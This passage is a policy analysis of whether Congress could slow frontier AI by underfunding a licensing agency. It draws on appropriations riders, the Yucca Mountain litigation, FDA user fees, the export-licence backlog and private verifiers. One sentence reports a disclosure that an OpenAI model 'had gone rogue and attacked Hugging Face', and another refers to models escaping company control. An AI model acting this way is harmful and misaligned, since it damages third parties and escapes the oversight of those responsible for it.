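The rider that Congress first adopted for fiscal 2016 avoids this. It bars the FDA from using its money even to acknowledge an application for research in which someone deliberately gives a human embryo a heritable genetic change. It also treats the FDA as never having received the application, so the 30 days can't begin.

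According to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, the text for fiscal 2027 has the same two parts. The FDA may not use funds to receive such an application, and no such application may go into effect. The second part is really a ban rather than a limit on spending, but it is in a spending law, so legislators have to renew it with the rest of that law.

House appropriators put the original rider into their agriculture bill in 2015. The clause names the research it prevents, so they could hardly have disguised its purpose. Its long life is weaker evidence than it might seem that a similar restriction on AI licensing would last, because for most of that time few American clinics were pressing to edit embryos for pregnancy. Frontier AI developers would be under much more pressure to get their applications through.

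If a licensing law treated the agency's silence as approval, an appropriator trying to slow AI would need more than a small budget. The appropriator would also need wording to stop the approval deadline from running, such as a clause deeming that applications never arrived. That clause would be much harder to explain than a small budget, which is easy to pass off as thrift.

### Yucca Mountain

The closest case to an unfunded AI licence is Yucca Mountain, a ridge in Nevada where the federal government planned to bury its most radioactive nuclear waste. It is the closest because the money stopped without any clause forbidding officials to spend it. The Energy Department needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build the site and applied in 2008. The law gave the commission three years to decide, with a possible fourth.

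Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who led the Senate's Democratic majority, had fought the project for years, and President Obama had promised to end it. His Energy Department tried to withdraw its own application in 2010. Congress provided no new money for the review after fiscal 2011, and the commission shut the review down with about $11 million left.

Aiken County in South Carolina, which is next to a large federal store of nuclear waste, sued along with two states and others. In August 2013, in a case called *In re Aiken County*, the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the commission to restart the licensing process. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote that an agency with money for a job the law requires must do it. The commission couldn't refuse merely because it disliked the policy or guessed that Congress would provide no more money.

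Judge Merrick Garland dissented, arguing that the court was ordering the commission to do something useless because the remaining money was far too little to finish the review. He was largely right. The commission's staff used the money to complete a safety report in early 2015, but the commission still hadn't decided whether to grant the licence.

The agency had clearly breached a statutory deadline and the applicant's allies had a court order, but they still didn't get a decision. A court can make an agency spend the money it has, but it can't appropriate more, which favours anyone who wants an unfunded agency to stay that way. The main weakness in the plan to underfund an AI licensing agency is leftover money, because a court could order the agency to spend it. An agency that Congress had never funded would have none.

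The case was unusually favourable to delay in one respect, because the applicant was a federal department whose own leaders wanted the application to fail. OpenAI or Anthropic would want its application approved.

### Suing an agency that is merely slow

A developer has better legal arguments against a thinly funded agency than against one with no staff, because the thinly funded agency has reviewers and is choosing what they work on. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets courts order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but it doesn't define how long a delay must be to count as unreasonable.

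Courts usually turn to six considerations from a 1984 appeals ruling, *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, which lawyers shorten to TRAC:

1. The time that the agency takes must follow some "rule of reason".
2. If Congress set a timetable, it helps to show what is reasonable.
3. Delay is harder to excuse when people's health or welfare is at stake than when the matter is purely economic.
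4. The court should consider what other work would suffer if it hurried this decision along.
5. It should look at who the delay harms, and how badly.
6. It needn't find that anyone behaved improperly.

The last point helps a developer who suspects that the delay is deliberate, because the developer can argue that the wait is unreasonable without proving that anyone planned it.

The fourth usually causes trouble for an applicant stuck in a queue. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), a generic drug maker sued the FDA for missing a 180-day deadline set by Congress. The same appeals court agreed that the FDA had missed the deadline but refused to order faster decisions on Barr's applications, because moving Barr to the front would only have pushed everyone else back without getting any more drugs reviewed.

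A court order that moves one developer up the queue doesn't shorten the queue. In the earlier example, the thinly funded AI agency receives 40 applications a year and can decide 25, so a developer in thirtieth place may wait until the following year. If the developer sues and the judge moves it to first place, the agency still decides 25 applications, and the company that was in twenty-fifth place waits instead.

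The judges in *Barr* left room for a different result where an agency singles out one applicant for bad treatment or shows complete indifference to a deadline. An AI agency that set aside one company's application while deciding its rivals' later ones would risk that result. But an agency that took applications in order and published its backlog could probably defend its delays for years, even if an appropriator had kept its budget small on purpose, because the agency itself would be acting in good faith and the appropriator's motive would be a separate question.

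Even a developer that won in court would get only a decision, which could be a refusal. Under pressure from a judge, the agency might prefer to refuse, since officials could more easily defend asking for further tests than approving a model they had barely examined.

The lawsuit also takes time. The Yucca Mountain plaintiffs waited about two years for their order, including a year in which the court waited to see whether Congress would resolve the matter. That delay matters less for a nuclear waste site meant to last thousands of years than for an AI model, which its developer would probably have replaced by then. The developer might do better to spend the lawsuit money on lobbying Congress for more reviewers, which would also help its competitors.

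Lawsuits over permit delays therefore pose little threat to legislators who underfund the agency to create a queue, if judges only enforce fair treatment within that queue.

### If releasing a model counts as speech

A court applying free-speech law might rule that the government could not make a developer wait for a licence at all.

The First Amendment makes judges suspicious of any rule that requires people to get permission before they speak, which lawyers call a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema manager showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. He was convicted, though Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the state's system could keep a lawful film off the screen for too long while its owner fought the censors.

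*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of possible limits on AI, treats a licence to release a model as this kind of restraint if the First Amendment applies. It lists four safeguards that courts would then look for: clear standards, a prompt decision, a chance to go to court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

An unfunded licence would fail the promptness test. It might also fail on clear standards, since an agency with no staff can't write any. Mark and Scher estimate that a major rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days out for public comment, and up to 90 more days in a final review. That is up to 240 days, not counting the time spent drafting the rule.

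A statutory deadline might not save an underfunded licensing scheme in court. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), the city gave its police chief 30 days to decide on licences for sexually oriented businesses, but officials first had to inspect the premises, and the inspectors had no deadline. The Supreme Court found that this didn't guarantee a prompt decision. An AI law that required a decision within 90 days, but only after government evaluators had finished their tests, could have the same defect if the government had too few evaluators.

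Whether any of this applies depends on how a court classifies a model. Mark and Scher argue that a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are probably not protected speech, because people don't discuss ideas by exchanging trillions of parameters and weights work more like instructions to a machine. They think the algorithms that engineers write to train models probably are protected, and so is the text that people produce with a model, as an extension of the user's own speech.

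A licence to release a model would affect all three to some extent. A developer's lawyers would no doubt talk about the users' words, and the government's lawyers about the weights.

The government could also argue that an AI license doesn't need the same safeguards, because courts don't demand them of permits that regulate only when, where or how people speak, not what they say. A safety test might qualify if it measured only what a model can do. But testers often find out whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon by asking it and reading the answer, and a judge could see that as regulating content. Mark and Scher consider both outcomes possible. They point out that courts have let the government restrict software for what it does, including code that helps people make untraceable guns.

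They expect a well-designed approval system to survive. Much of their confidence comes from the procedural safeguards they think it would have, and deliberately underfunding the agency would remove the most important one.

A defeat here would hurt the strategy badly. A court that finds an unlawful prior restraint can stop the government from enforcing the licence requirement, rather than just telling the agency to hurry up, as it would for unreasonable delay. A developer might get a temporary order blocking enforcement within weeks. Losing would end both the queue that Dave, the imaginary lobbyist, wanted and the reviews that Ruth had asked Congress to fund.

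That outcome seems less likely than not, because the law is unsettled and judges take national security seriously. But anyone relying on an underfunded agency to hold back the world's best-funded AI companies should expect them to pursue it.

### What carries over to AI

The mechanism carries over reasonably well to AI licensing. Congress can leave a permit requirement in force but withhold the money for granting permits, and applicants may then wait for decades. The Supreme Court has upheld this result at least once. Two courts ordered officials to change course, in cases about horses and nuclear waste, but neither questioned Congress's right to withhold funding.

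A campaigner who quietly underfunded an AI agency couldn't claim to be following these precedents, because the people behind them acted openly. Sweeney announced what the horse amendment was for, the Violence Policy Center boasted about the gun bar, Reid campaigned nationally against Yucca Mountain, and the embryo rider's purpose is written in its text. Members of Congress might not have read every page of these enormous spending bills, but nobody had lied to them about the relevant ones.

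Openness also had a legal use. Olson and colleagues told the justices that Congress can suspend an ordinary law through a spending law, as long as it does so clearly. The gun bar met that standard because it named the applications that ATF couldn't act on, and committee reports explained why. Officials who returned Bean's application unprocessed were following Congress's instructions.

If the shortage were hidden, officials would have no such instruction. The AI agency would still have a duty to decide applications, so its head could in good faith look for other money, much as the Agriculture Department did. A lawsuit like Aiken County's could also seek to make the agency use any funds left over from another year. The appropriator couldn't prevent this by stating that Congress wanted no licences granted, because that would reveal the strategy.

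An appropriations rider matters less if the agency has no other money. The Yucca Mountain licensing review stalled without a rider, and the court order to resume it made almost no difference. Covert underfunding would therefore work best at an agency with no reserves, no fee income and no other office that could take over its work.

Past applicants were also much easier to keep waiting than frontier AI developers would be. People with felony convictions have little support in Congress, and three horse slaughter plants could not overcome a landslide vote. Frontier developers have billions of dollars and a president who wants them to win a race. His administration took about two months to start dismantling a bar on restoring gun rights that had outlasted five presidents, and it would have at least as much reason to help AI companies stuck waiting for licenses. Campaigners who objected might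 have no standing to sue, like the Humane Society when it tried to enforce the horse amendment directly.

People who want slower AI could borrow a different idea from Congress that needs no secrecy. In December 2001, Congress barred the federal trucking regulator from spending money to process applications from Mexican companies that wanted to operate in the American interior. The ban applied only until the regulator had put specific safety requirements in place, as Kollar-Kotelly describes in her ruling on the horses. The regulator issued its rules the following March, and the president lifted a separate moratorium on the trucks in November.

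An AI version could withhold money for granting licences until the agency had adopted adequate safety tests. Legislators would know they were voting for a delay, and developers would know what would end it. A covert campaigner can't offer those terms, because writing them down would reveal the intended delay. He also may not want to, if he hopes the delay will continue after the tests are adopted.

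## What a thin budget does to approvals and to AI progress

An agency with no money never issues a licence, but at a thinly funded one, an AI developer's wait depends on how many applications arrive, how much work each one takes and how long the shortage has lasted.

### How the queue grows

Suppose developers file *a* applications a year and the agency has enough staff to decide *c* of them. If *a* is larger than *c*, the backlog grows by *a − c* every year, and after *t* years it holds (*a − c*)*t* applications. The agency takes them in order, so a developer who applies at that point has to wait while it clears all the earlier ones, at a rate of *c* a year. That takes about

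(*a − c*)*t* / *c* years,

and the review of the developer's own application comes on top.

In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 12 applications a year, and each takes 2.5 staff-years to review (five people working for six months, say). The agency needs 30 reviewers to keep up. If Congress pays for only 24, the agency can decide 9.6 applications a year, and the backlog grows by 2.4 a year. After three years, 7.2 applications are waiting, and a new applicant faces a nine-month wait. With 15 reviewers, the agency decides six applications a year, and someone who applies after three years faces a three-year wait.

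| Reviewers | Decisions a year | Backlog after three years | Wait for a new applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 0 | none |
| 24 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 9 months |
| 15 | 6 | 18 | 3 years |

Cutting the number of reviewers from 24 to 15 makes the staff shortage two and a half times as large but the wait four times as long, because more applications pile up and fewer people clear them.

The wait also takes time to build. With 24 reviewers, it reaches only three months by the end of the first year, which developers might barely notice among other release delays. To get a long queue from a mildly underfunded agency, an appropriator would have to keep the budget down for several years in a row. A later Congress could stop the queue growing by funding six more reviewers, though clearing it would take more than that.

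Real applications wouldn't arrive this evenly. Three companies might apply in the same month because each wants to match the others, and then even 30 reviewers would have a backlog for a while. Reviewers would also get faster with practice, and some would leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they were reviewing.

A bigger problem with the formula is that it assumes developers will keep filing 12 applications a year however long the queue gets. They would more likely combine several updates into one release. If that cut the total to six a year, the agency would need only 15 reviewers, and 24 could easily keep pace. Those 24 could still keep pace if the combined applications were harder to review and took four staff-years each.

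If developers start combining releases only after three years, the 24 reviewers would still clear the existing backlog in another two years. An agency with 15 reviewers would receive six applications a year and decide six, so its backlog would stay at 18 and every new applicant would wait three years. In practice, developers would probably withdraw many of those applications, since few would still want to release a three-year-old model.

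Whether developers can combine releases depends on how the law defines a new model. A sponsor who wanted a queue could write the law to require a separate licence for every significant update, and defend this on safety grounds because updates sometimes make a model more dangerous. But an overworked agency would have a strong incentive to interpret the requirement loosely.

### Later releases and slower progress

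A licensing delay doesn't necessarily slow the pace of releases. Suppose a company finishes a new model every January and July, and each model waits nine months for a licence. The model finished in January 2028 comes out in October, and the July model comes out the following April. The releases are still six months apart, and each is as big an improvement on the last as it would have been without the licence. The only change in pace is one unusually long gap when the requirement begins.

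A growing wait does slow public progress. With 24 reviewers and 12 applications a year, the wait grows by three months every year, so models that a company finishes 12 months apart come out 15 months apart. Public progress then runs at 80% of its former speed. With 15 reviewers, the same models come out two years apart, and progress runs at half speed. The new speed as a share of the old one is *c/a*, the fraction of applications that the agency can handle.

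The slowdown lasts only while the wait for approval keeps growing, and developers would respond to a growing wait by filing less often. Once they file no more applications than the agency can decide, the wait stops growing and the slowdown becomes a fixed delay. So a thin budget might slow public progress for a few years, after which progress would return to roughly its old speed but remain delayed, with fewer releases and larger jumps between them.

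Even the fixed delay depends on whether the agency lets a developer swap in a newer model while keeping its place in the queue. If it does, a company that applied in January can substitute its July model before the review starts. The queue would then limit how many models the company releases, but each one would be close to the best it had. To test what it approves, the agency would at least have to require that the model stay the same once testing began.

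### The gap between internal and public models

If only release requires a licence, a developer can still train its next model and use the finished one internally. Companies already have unreleased models. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, announced it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. A queue for licences would keep such models inside the company for longer.

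How far internal models would get ahead of public ones depends on the speed of progress. One common measure is the task horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 4.8 (2^2.25) in nine months. So if the best public model can manage a ten-hour task, an internal model nine months ahead can manage a 48-hour task, which is more than a working week.

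The figure depends on the doubling time. If horizons double every seven months instead of every four, a nine-month wait puts internal models about 2.4 times ahead. The figure also measures only horizon length, and a model with a horizon 4.8 times as long isn't 4.8 times as useful or as dangerous. Still, the gap would be far larger than any the government caused in the summer of 2026. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts the restricted rollout of GPT-5.6 at two weeks. At the four-month rate, horizons grow about 8% in that time.

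Whether this gap is good depends on which danger from AI is the concern. Keeping a new model from the public for nine months helps if the danger is that criminals will use it to break into hospitals. But a release licence does little to stop the model itself from behaving badly, or a few companies from gaining too much power, because the company would be running its most capable systems where outsiders can see them least, and could use them to help build the next one.

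According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools. A model stuck in a licensing queue could do the same, because it can have network access before it goes on sale.

A release licence might slow training indirectly by reducing revenue. A company that can't sell its new model for nine months has less income to spend on the next one, and investors may become more cautious. But the chips that would have served the new model's customers are free for training during the delay. It isn't obvious which effect would be bigger, and a developer with plenty of cash could probably absorb the lost income for some time.

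### A licence on training

A licence on training acts earlier, and here even a constant wait can slow progress, because it delays each new model. A company might spend six months training a model, then use what it learns to design the next one. If it can't apply to train the next model until it has the design, and the wait is nine months, each generation takes 15 months rather than six.

The company would try to avoid this by applying early. If the agency accepted a rough plan, such as "a general-purpose model using up to this much computing power", the company could file for its 2029 model while still waiting to train the 2028 one. The waits would overlap, and the effect would shrink to a fixed delay. Lawmakers could prevent that by requiring every application to include safety results from the company's previous model. The rule wouldn't look suspicious, because an honest regulator might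 well want those results too.

Developers can also improve their systems without a big new training run. They can experiment on models too small to need a licence, build better software around an existing model, or keep training that model if its licence allows. Progress would therefore slow less than the jump from six months to 15 suggests.

An agency that licensed large training runs instead of releases might receive fewer applications, and it would have no finished models to test, so the same budget would cover more of them and the queue would be shorter. But while officials can see when a company releases a model, they may need investigators to find out whether it has started training one, and a thinly funded agency would have few investigators.

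A shortage of reviewers would therefore slow AI development much more under a training licence than under a release licence. A company waiting for a release licence can still use its finished model internally, but waiting for a training licence delays internal models too.

Current proposals differ in what a staff shortage could delay. Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, which covers release, an understaffed agency could hold up products while training continued much as before. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which also covers development plans, a shortage could hold up training itself.

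### What more reviewers did for drug approvals

All of this assumes that the number of reviewers determines the wait, and there is decent evidence from drug regulation that it does. The FDA had fallen behind on approvals by the early 1990s because it lacked staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008), and in 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to help pay for reviews. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

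The fees came with deadlines, so either could have been the cause. In *Approval Times For New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) tried to separate the effect of staffing from that of the funding source. They looked at 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than its source.

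The timing supports the researchers. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) reports that staff numbers had been growing quickly for about five years before the fees began, because Congress had increased the agency's ordinary budget. Mark Fendrick, one of the researchers, said that anyone who wanted faster reviews should "hire more people."

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Commands and Estimates*, Carpenter's statistical notes behind the study, compares applications after allowing for the company, the disease and the year. One calculation gives 2.4 months per 100 staff and another gives 6. Carpenter also warns that the study is observational, so it can't fully separate the effect of new staff from other changes at the FDA in the same years.

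The FDA's drug reviewers and their colleagues averaged about 1,300 people in the data, so adding 100 was an increase of roughly 8%. The typical review in the study's calculations took about two years, so saving 3.3 months shortened it by nearly 14%. Waits therefore shrank by a larger percentage than staff grew. A queue would behave that way, since extra reviewers handle new applications and also reduce the backlog, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

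The 3.3 months can't be applied directly to AI. A hundred people would be more than three times the entire staff that the invented agency needs. The FDA was also mostly growing during the period studied, while the strategy needs an agency that is too small from the start. Such an agency would have no experienced reviewers to train new ones, and it would still be working out what to ask of applicants when the first applications arrived.

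Overloaded reviewers might also approve models more carelessly, although the nearest evidence is about deadlines rather than staffing. A later study led by Carpenter found that drugs approved under deadline pressure were more likely to have safety problems afterwards, KFF Health News reports.

### The export-licence backlog

The Commerce Department, which several AI bills would put in charge of frontier models, already runs a licensing system that has been falling behind. American companies that need a licence from its Bureau of Industry and Security to sell sensitive technology abroad, including advanced AI chips, can't ship until they get it. In fiscal 2023 the bureau took 38 days on average and refused only 2% of 37,943 applications, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025).

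By August 2025 thousands of licence applications were stuck, and one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Nvidia had announced on 14 July that the government had promised it licences to sell its H20 chip in China, but it had received none by the end of the month.

Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation, found that nearly a fifth of the 218 staff in the bureau's licensing unit had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, and the bureau processed about a quarter fewer licences that year.

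Members of the chip industry's trade association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export to allies such as Canada and Japan. Bloomberg compared this with 38 days in fiscal 2023, but that figure covers all licence types and destinations, so the true increase could be larger or smaller than double.

The backlog formula gives a rough idea of how much of the delay came from lost capacity. Applications fell by 15% in 2025, according to a person familiar with the bureau. If the bureau had received about as many in 2024 as in fiscal 2023, and had kept up with them, it would have received around 32,300 in 2025 and processed about 28,500. That would have left 3,800 undecided, and someone applying at the end of the year would have waited about seven weeks longer than usual.

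That agrees fairly well with reports of thousands of stuck applications, but it doesn't explain why some companies had been waiting more than a year by August 2026, when the bureau's own norm is 90 days. The head of the US-China Business Council described these waits to NPR in a report carried by WXXI News as *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). In a survey by the council, 95% of 31 firms selling to China said they faced delays. The council represents those firms, so it has an interest in complaining, but it is unlikely to have overstated a year-long wait by accident.

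Those companies probably waited for reasons besides a shortage of reviewers. Early in 2025 the bureau told licensing officers to stop processing licences, and the pause lasted months. Later the government shut down for 43 days. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence himself. The bureau handles more than a hundred applications a day, so it would struggle with that at any staffing level. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog.

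It is also unclear how much of the staff loss came from a lack of money. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had provided, or 10.5% of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Six Democratic senators called this illegal. But many staff left because they took buyouts or their superiors pushed them out. The bureau's budget rose 23% for fiscal 2026, with most of the increase going to enforcement officers rather than the people who decide licences.

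An AI agency's total budget could be just as misleading. An appropriator could vote to increase it but direct nearly all the new money to investigations or computer equipment, leaving the reviewers as short-handed as before. A colleague who checked only the total would think the agency was doing well.

The export bureau also shows that delays can fall unevenly on applicants. When companies complained about delays, Transport Topics reports, Kessler told them to call him to get a licence approved. The formula assumes that everyone waits their turn. If an AI agency worked like this, OpenAI and Google would call, and smaller developers with no contacts in Washington would do most of the waiting. The most advanced models, which people who want slower AI worry about most, might be delayed the least.

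All this happened under a president who wants to sell more American chips. He wanted fast decisions and didn't get them, and the same might happen at an AI agency, at least until a delay embarrassed him enough to fix it. So the case gives the strategy some support. But months of delay came from confusion among senior officials and the loss of experienced staff, and a small budget is only one possible cause of those problems.

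### What the missing staff would have done

People considering the strategy should weigh any delay against the work that the missing staff would have done. CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gives some idea of what that work is and what it costs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

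CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, including a loan from a federal technology fund. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's British counterpart has almost six times that amount and more than three times the staff.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the center to have a larger budget, estimated that the center would need $84 million a year to do all the jobs the Trump administration has given it, and that a limited version would need $26 million. Its staff talked to organisations that test AI models and compared their own figures with staffing in Britain.

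The limited version could run basic tests on new models and write baseline standards. It would have little capacity to help set up a network for banks and power companies to warn each other of AI-enabled attacks, and no capacity to add AI incidents to the industry's standards for emergency response. About $25 million of the larger budget would go to developing tests and standards, and about $14 million to running the tests and tracking what companies and foreign governments are doing.

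Other estimates fall in the same range. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. FedScoop reports that Obernolte told a House hearing in July that the center would eventually need closer to $100 million. The bill he sponsored to put the center into law provided $20 million. None of these figures includes the cost of deciding licence applications.

By these estimates, the center is already short of money. Companies can release models without its tests, so the shortage leads its tests to miss weaknesses instead of holding up releases. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the American center.

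Money is only part of the reason. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the government finds it hard to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry. A bigger budget would help with salaries, but it wouldn't keep the White House from removing another director. In April the White House removed the center's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. By October there was a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

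The strategy would also withhold little money. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the 30 reviewers in the invented example would cost $10.5 million a year, not counting computing, contractors or support staff. Paying for only 24 would save $2.1 million a year, and after three years developers would wait nine months. Real reviews might take far more work than the example assumes, but even a saving ten times as large would be small compared with what a frontier developer spends.

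An appropriator would have trouble explaining why the government couldn't provide $2.1 million. Developers would willingly pay it through a user fee if the law allowed one.

A staff shortage would also weaken the agency's oversight outside licence reviews. Suppose the agency has 30 technical staff, with 24 on reviews and six writing new tests and investigating accidents. Developers complain about the nine-month wait and some of them sue, but nobody sues over the lack of better tests, so the head moves the six to reviews. The queue stops growing. New applicants still wait about seven months because of the old backlog, but that delay is now fixed, so releases return to their old pace. Meanwhile, the agency is using last year's tests and has nobody to send when a model escapes from a company's control.

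Those better tests matter because there is still no standard way to check how safely AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) behave in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent booking a flight. If testers check only whether it booked the right flight, they can miss a serious mistake along the way. Somebody has to read through every step and then work out how to do that for thousands of tasks.

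Someone who wants slower AI might accept the loss. They could argue that if current tests catch so little, an agency with 30 reviewers would mostly give official approval to models that nobody understands, and nine months of delay would be worth more than that approval. Researchers outside government could use the time to learn how to make the next models safe. This is a serious argument if the licence covers training, because the more capable model wouldn't exist during the delay.

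The case for delay is much weaker for a licence on release. The model already exists, its developer is using it, and few people outside the company know what it can do. Power companies and hospitals could spend the nine months preparing for it, but someone would have to tell them what to prepare for. When Anthropic released Mythos, the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access to it weeks later, according to the Institute for Progress. Arranging that access and passing on what the testers learned is the kind of job an underfunded agency would leave undone.

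## Ways round a stalled agency

Developers facing a nine-month queue would have good reason to look for a way round it. They could offer to pay for the missing reviewers, hire a private firm to do the reviews, ask the president for an exemption, or build models just small enough to escape the law. Some might release models without a licence and hope nobody stopped them. Some of these routes would leave the public less protected than the queue would.

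### Paying for the missing reviewers

Drug companies once waited much longer for approval. According to Mary Olson (2002), the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug between 1980 and 1992. AIDS activists and other patient groups were as angry about the delays as the companies were.

Money was a large part of the problem. From 1985 the Reagan administration regularly proposed that the FDA charge companies fees and receive less from taxpayers. Woodcock and Junod's *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, the FDA's own history of the episode, calls this an annual game of "appropriations chicken". The White House put the fees in its budget, and the Democratic Congress rejected them and restored the taxpayer funding, more slowly each time. More than once the FDA warned its staff of possible layoffs.

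Drug companies didn't want fees either, and called the FDA's 1985 proposal a "tax on innovation". They particularly disliked paying fees that would go toward the national debt without speeding up any reviews.

Gerald Mossinghoff, who ran the drug makers' trade association, broke the deadlock. He had come from the Patent Office, which was funded by applicants' fees. His association agreed to support fees that were reasonable, came on top of the FDA's existing budget, paid only for reviews of drugs and biological products, and formed part of a long-term effort to improve those reviews. Getting a drug approved a month sooner was worth more to the companies than the fee.

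Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. In return for the fees, the FDA promised to clear its backlog and to decide on the most important drugs within six months and the rest within 12. The overdue applications alone equalled more than six months of new applications at the normal rate, according to BioCentury's *FDA claims success in speeding up approvals* (1994). The FDA later reported that it had reviewed all the overdue applications.

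*Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that between 1993 and 2001 the median approval time fell from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs and from 21 to six for priority drugs. Fees allowed the FDA to increase its review staff from about 1,300 to 2,300. Carpenter and colleagues found that the number of staff mattered much more than who paid them, so the fees probably helped mainly by increasing the number of staff. Congress has renewed the Act six times, according to the biotechnology trade group BIO (2026).

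Paying for reviewers would be an even easier decision for AI companies. In the earlier example, the agency lacked six reviewers, who would cost about $2.1 million a year. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the FRONTIER Act's floor for a "very large" developer, brings in that much in under four hours. If a new model would raise its revenue by just 1%, a nine-month delay would cost it $37.5 million in revenue. The company could pay for all six reviewers by itself, or even 60, and still spend less than it would lose from the delay.

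Developers would need Congress to let the agency keep the fees it collects. The fight over drug review fees took seven years, but AI companies wouldn't start by opposing the fees, as drug companies did, and Congress could add a short fee clause to a spending bill within months. Hiring would take longer. The FDA found that new reviewers needed about two years to become productive, and drug companies then hired away the best of them at double the pay.

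An agency with no staff would have trouble sending the bills. The first drug fees came late because the government had to find extra money to set up a billing system.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan produced in June, would have made underfunding difficult. It would have let the director of CAISI charge large developers fees and spend the money "without further appropriation", so appropriators couldn't have cut off the center's funding just by leaving it out of a bill. July's FRONTIER Act has no such clause. Even under the June draft, though, the director would have needed someone to write a regulation setting the fees.

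Fees do more for safety than the other routes because they pay for people to examine models, but the FDA's experience with them was mixed. Its drug fees could pay only for drug reviews, and between 1992 and 2001 its other programmes lost about 1,000 staff. It also inspected fewer medical device factories. An AI agency under the same rule might neglect its investigations. The June draft avoided this by letting fees also pay for the center's other work.

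GAO also found that safety withdrawals rose after the fees began, from 1.56% of drugs approved in 1993–96 to 5.34% of those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA objected that the numbers were too small to mean much. It has a point, because the share rose only from 3.10% in the eight years before the Act to 3.47% in the eight years after it.

Fees also don't guarantee quick approval. The FDA's deadlines applied to its decisions, so a reviewer short of time could meet one by telling the company what still needed fixing. The FDA approved 54% of standard applications in the first round of review in 1998, but only 37% in 2001. Developers might prefer automatic approval if the agency hasn't responded by a deadline, which would end the queue but let through models that nobody had checked.

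### Private verifiers

If the government couldn't hire enough reviewers, developers could pay private assessors to do the reviews. The June draft contains most of the provisions this would need. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent verification organisation, the same kind of private assessor that appears in the FRONTIER Act, to audit them every six months. These audits wouldn't decide whether a model could go on sale, but a licensing law could accept a verifier's report in place of a government review.

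The agency would still have to license the verifiers. Under the draft, the director would have to find that a verifier was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was good enough to keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level.

If approving a verifier takes 2.5 staff-years, the same as reviewing a model in the earlier example, approving three would take 7.5 staff-years, mostly as a one-off. Reviewing 12 models takes 30 staff-years every year. An agency with only 15 reviewers could put half of them on verifiers and finish in a year. The verifiers could then hire as many people as developers would pay for, and the queue would disappear. Private verification would therefore overcome a small budget fairly quickly, but it wouldn't help if the agency had no budget at all, because it would have no staff to approve the first verifier.

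The June draft would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year of the law passing, even if none exist. Under the July bill, the deadline starts to run only after the first verifier is licensed. If Congress made either rule a condition of a release licence, a lack of verifiers could block releases under the June wording but not under the July wording.

Private verifiers could do good reviews because they could match the salaries that AI companies offer, which the government struggles to do. But developers choose and pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier may lose clients to a lenient one. The draft tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules, and it would require the director to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous.

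According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, verifiers would also be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Victims couldn't sue a careless verifier, so catching one would be largely up to the agency. An agency with too few staff to review models might also have too few to notice that a verifier's audits had become lax.

California's governor signed a law on verifiers, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how to select and regulate them. According to the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have let a developer facing a lawsuit use a verifier's certificate as evidence of reasonable care, and let the state charge verifiers fees to cover its costs. The digest of the final law mentions neither provision.

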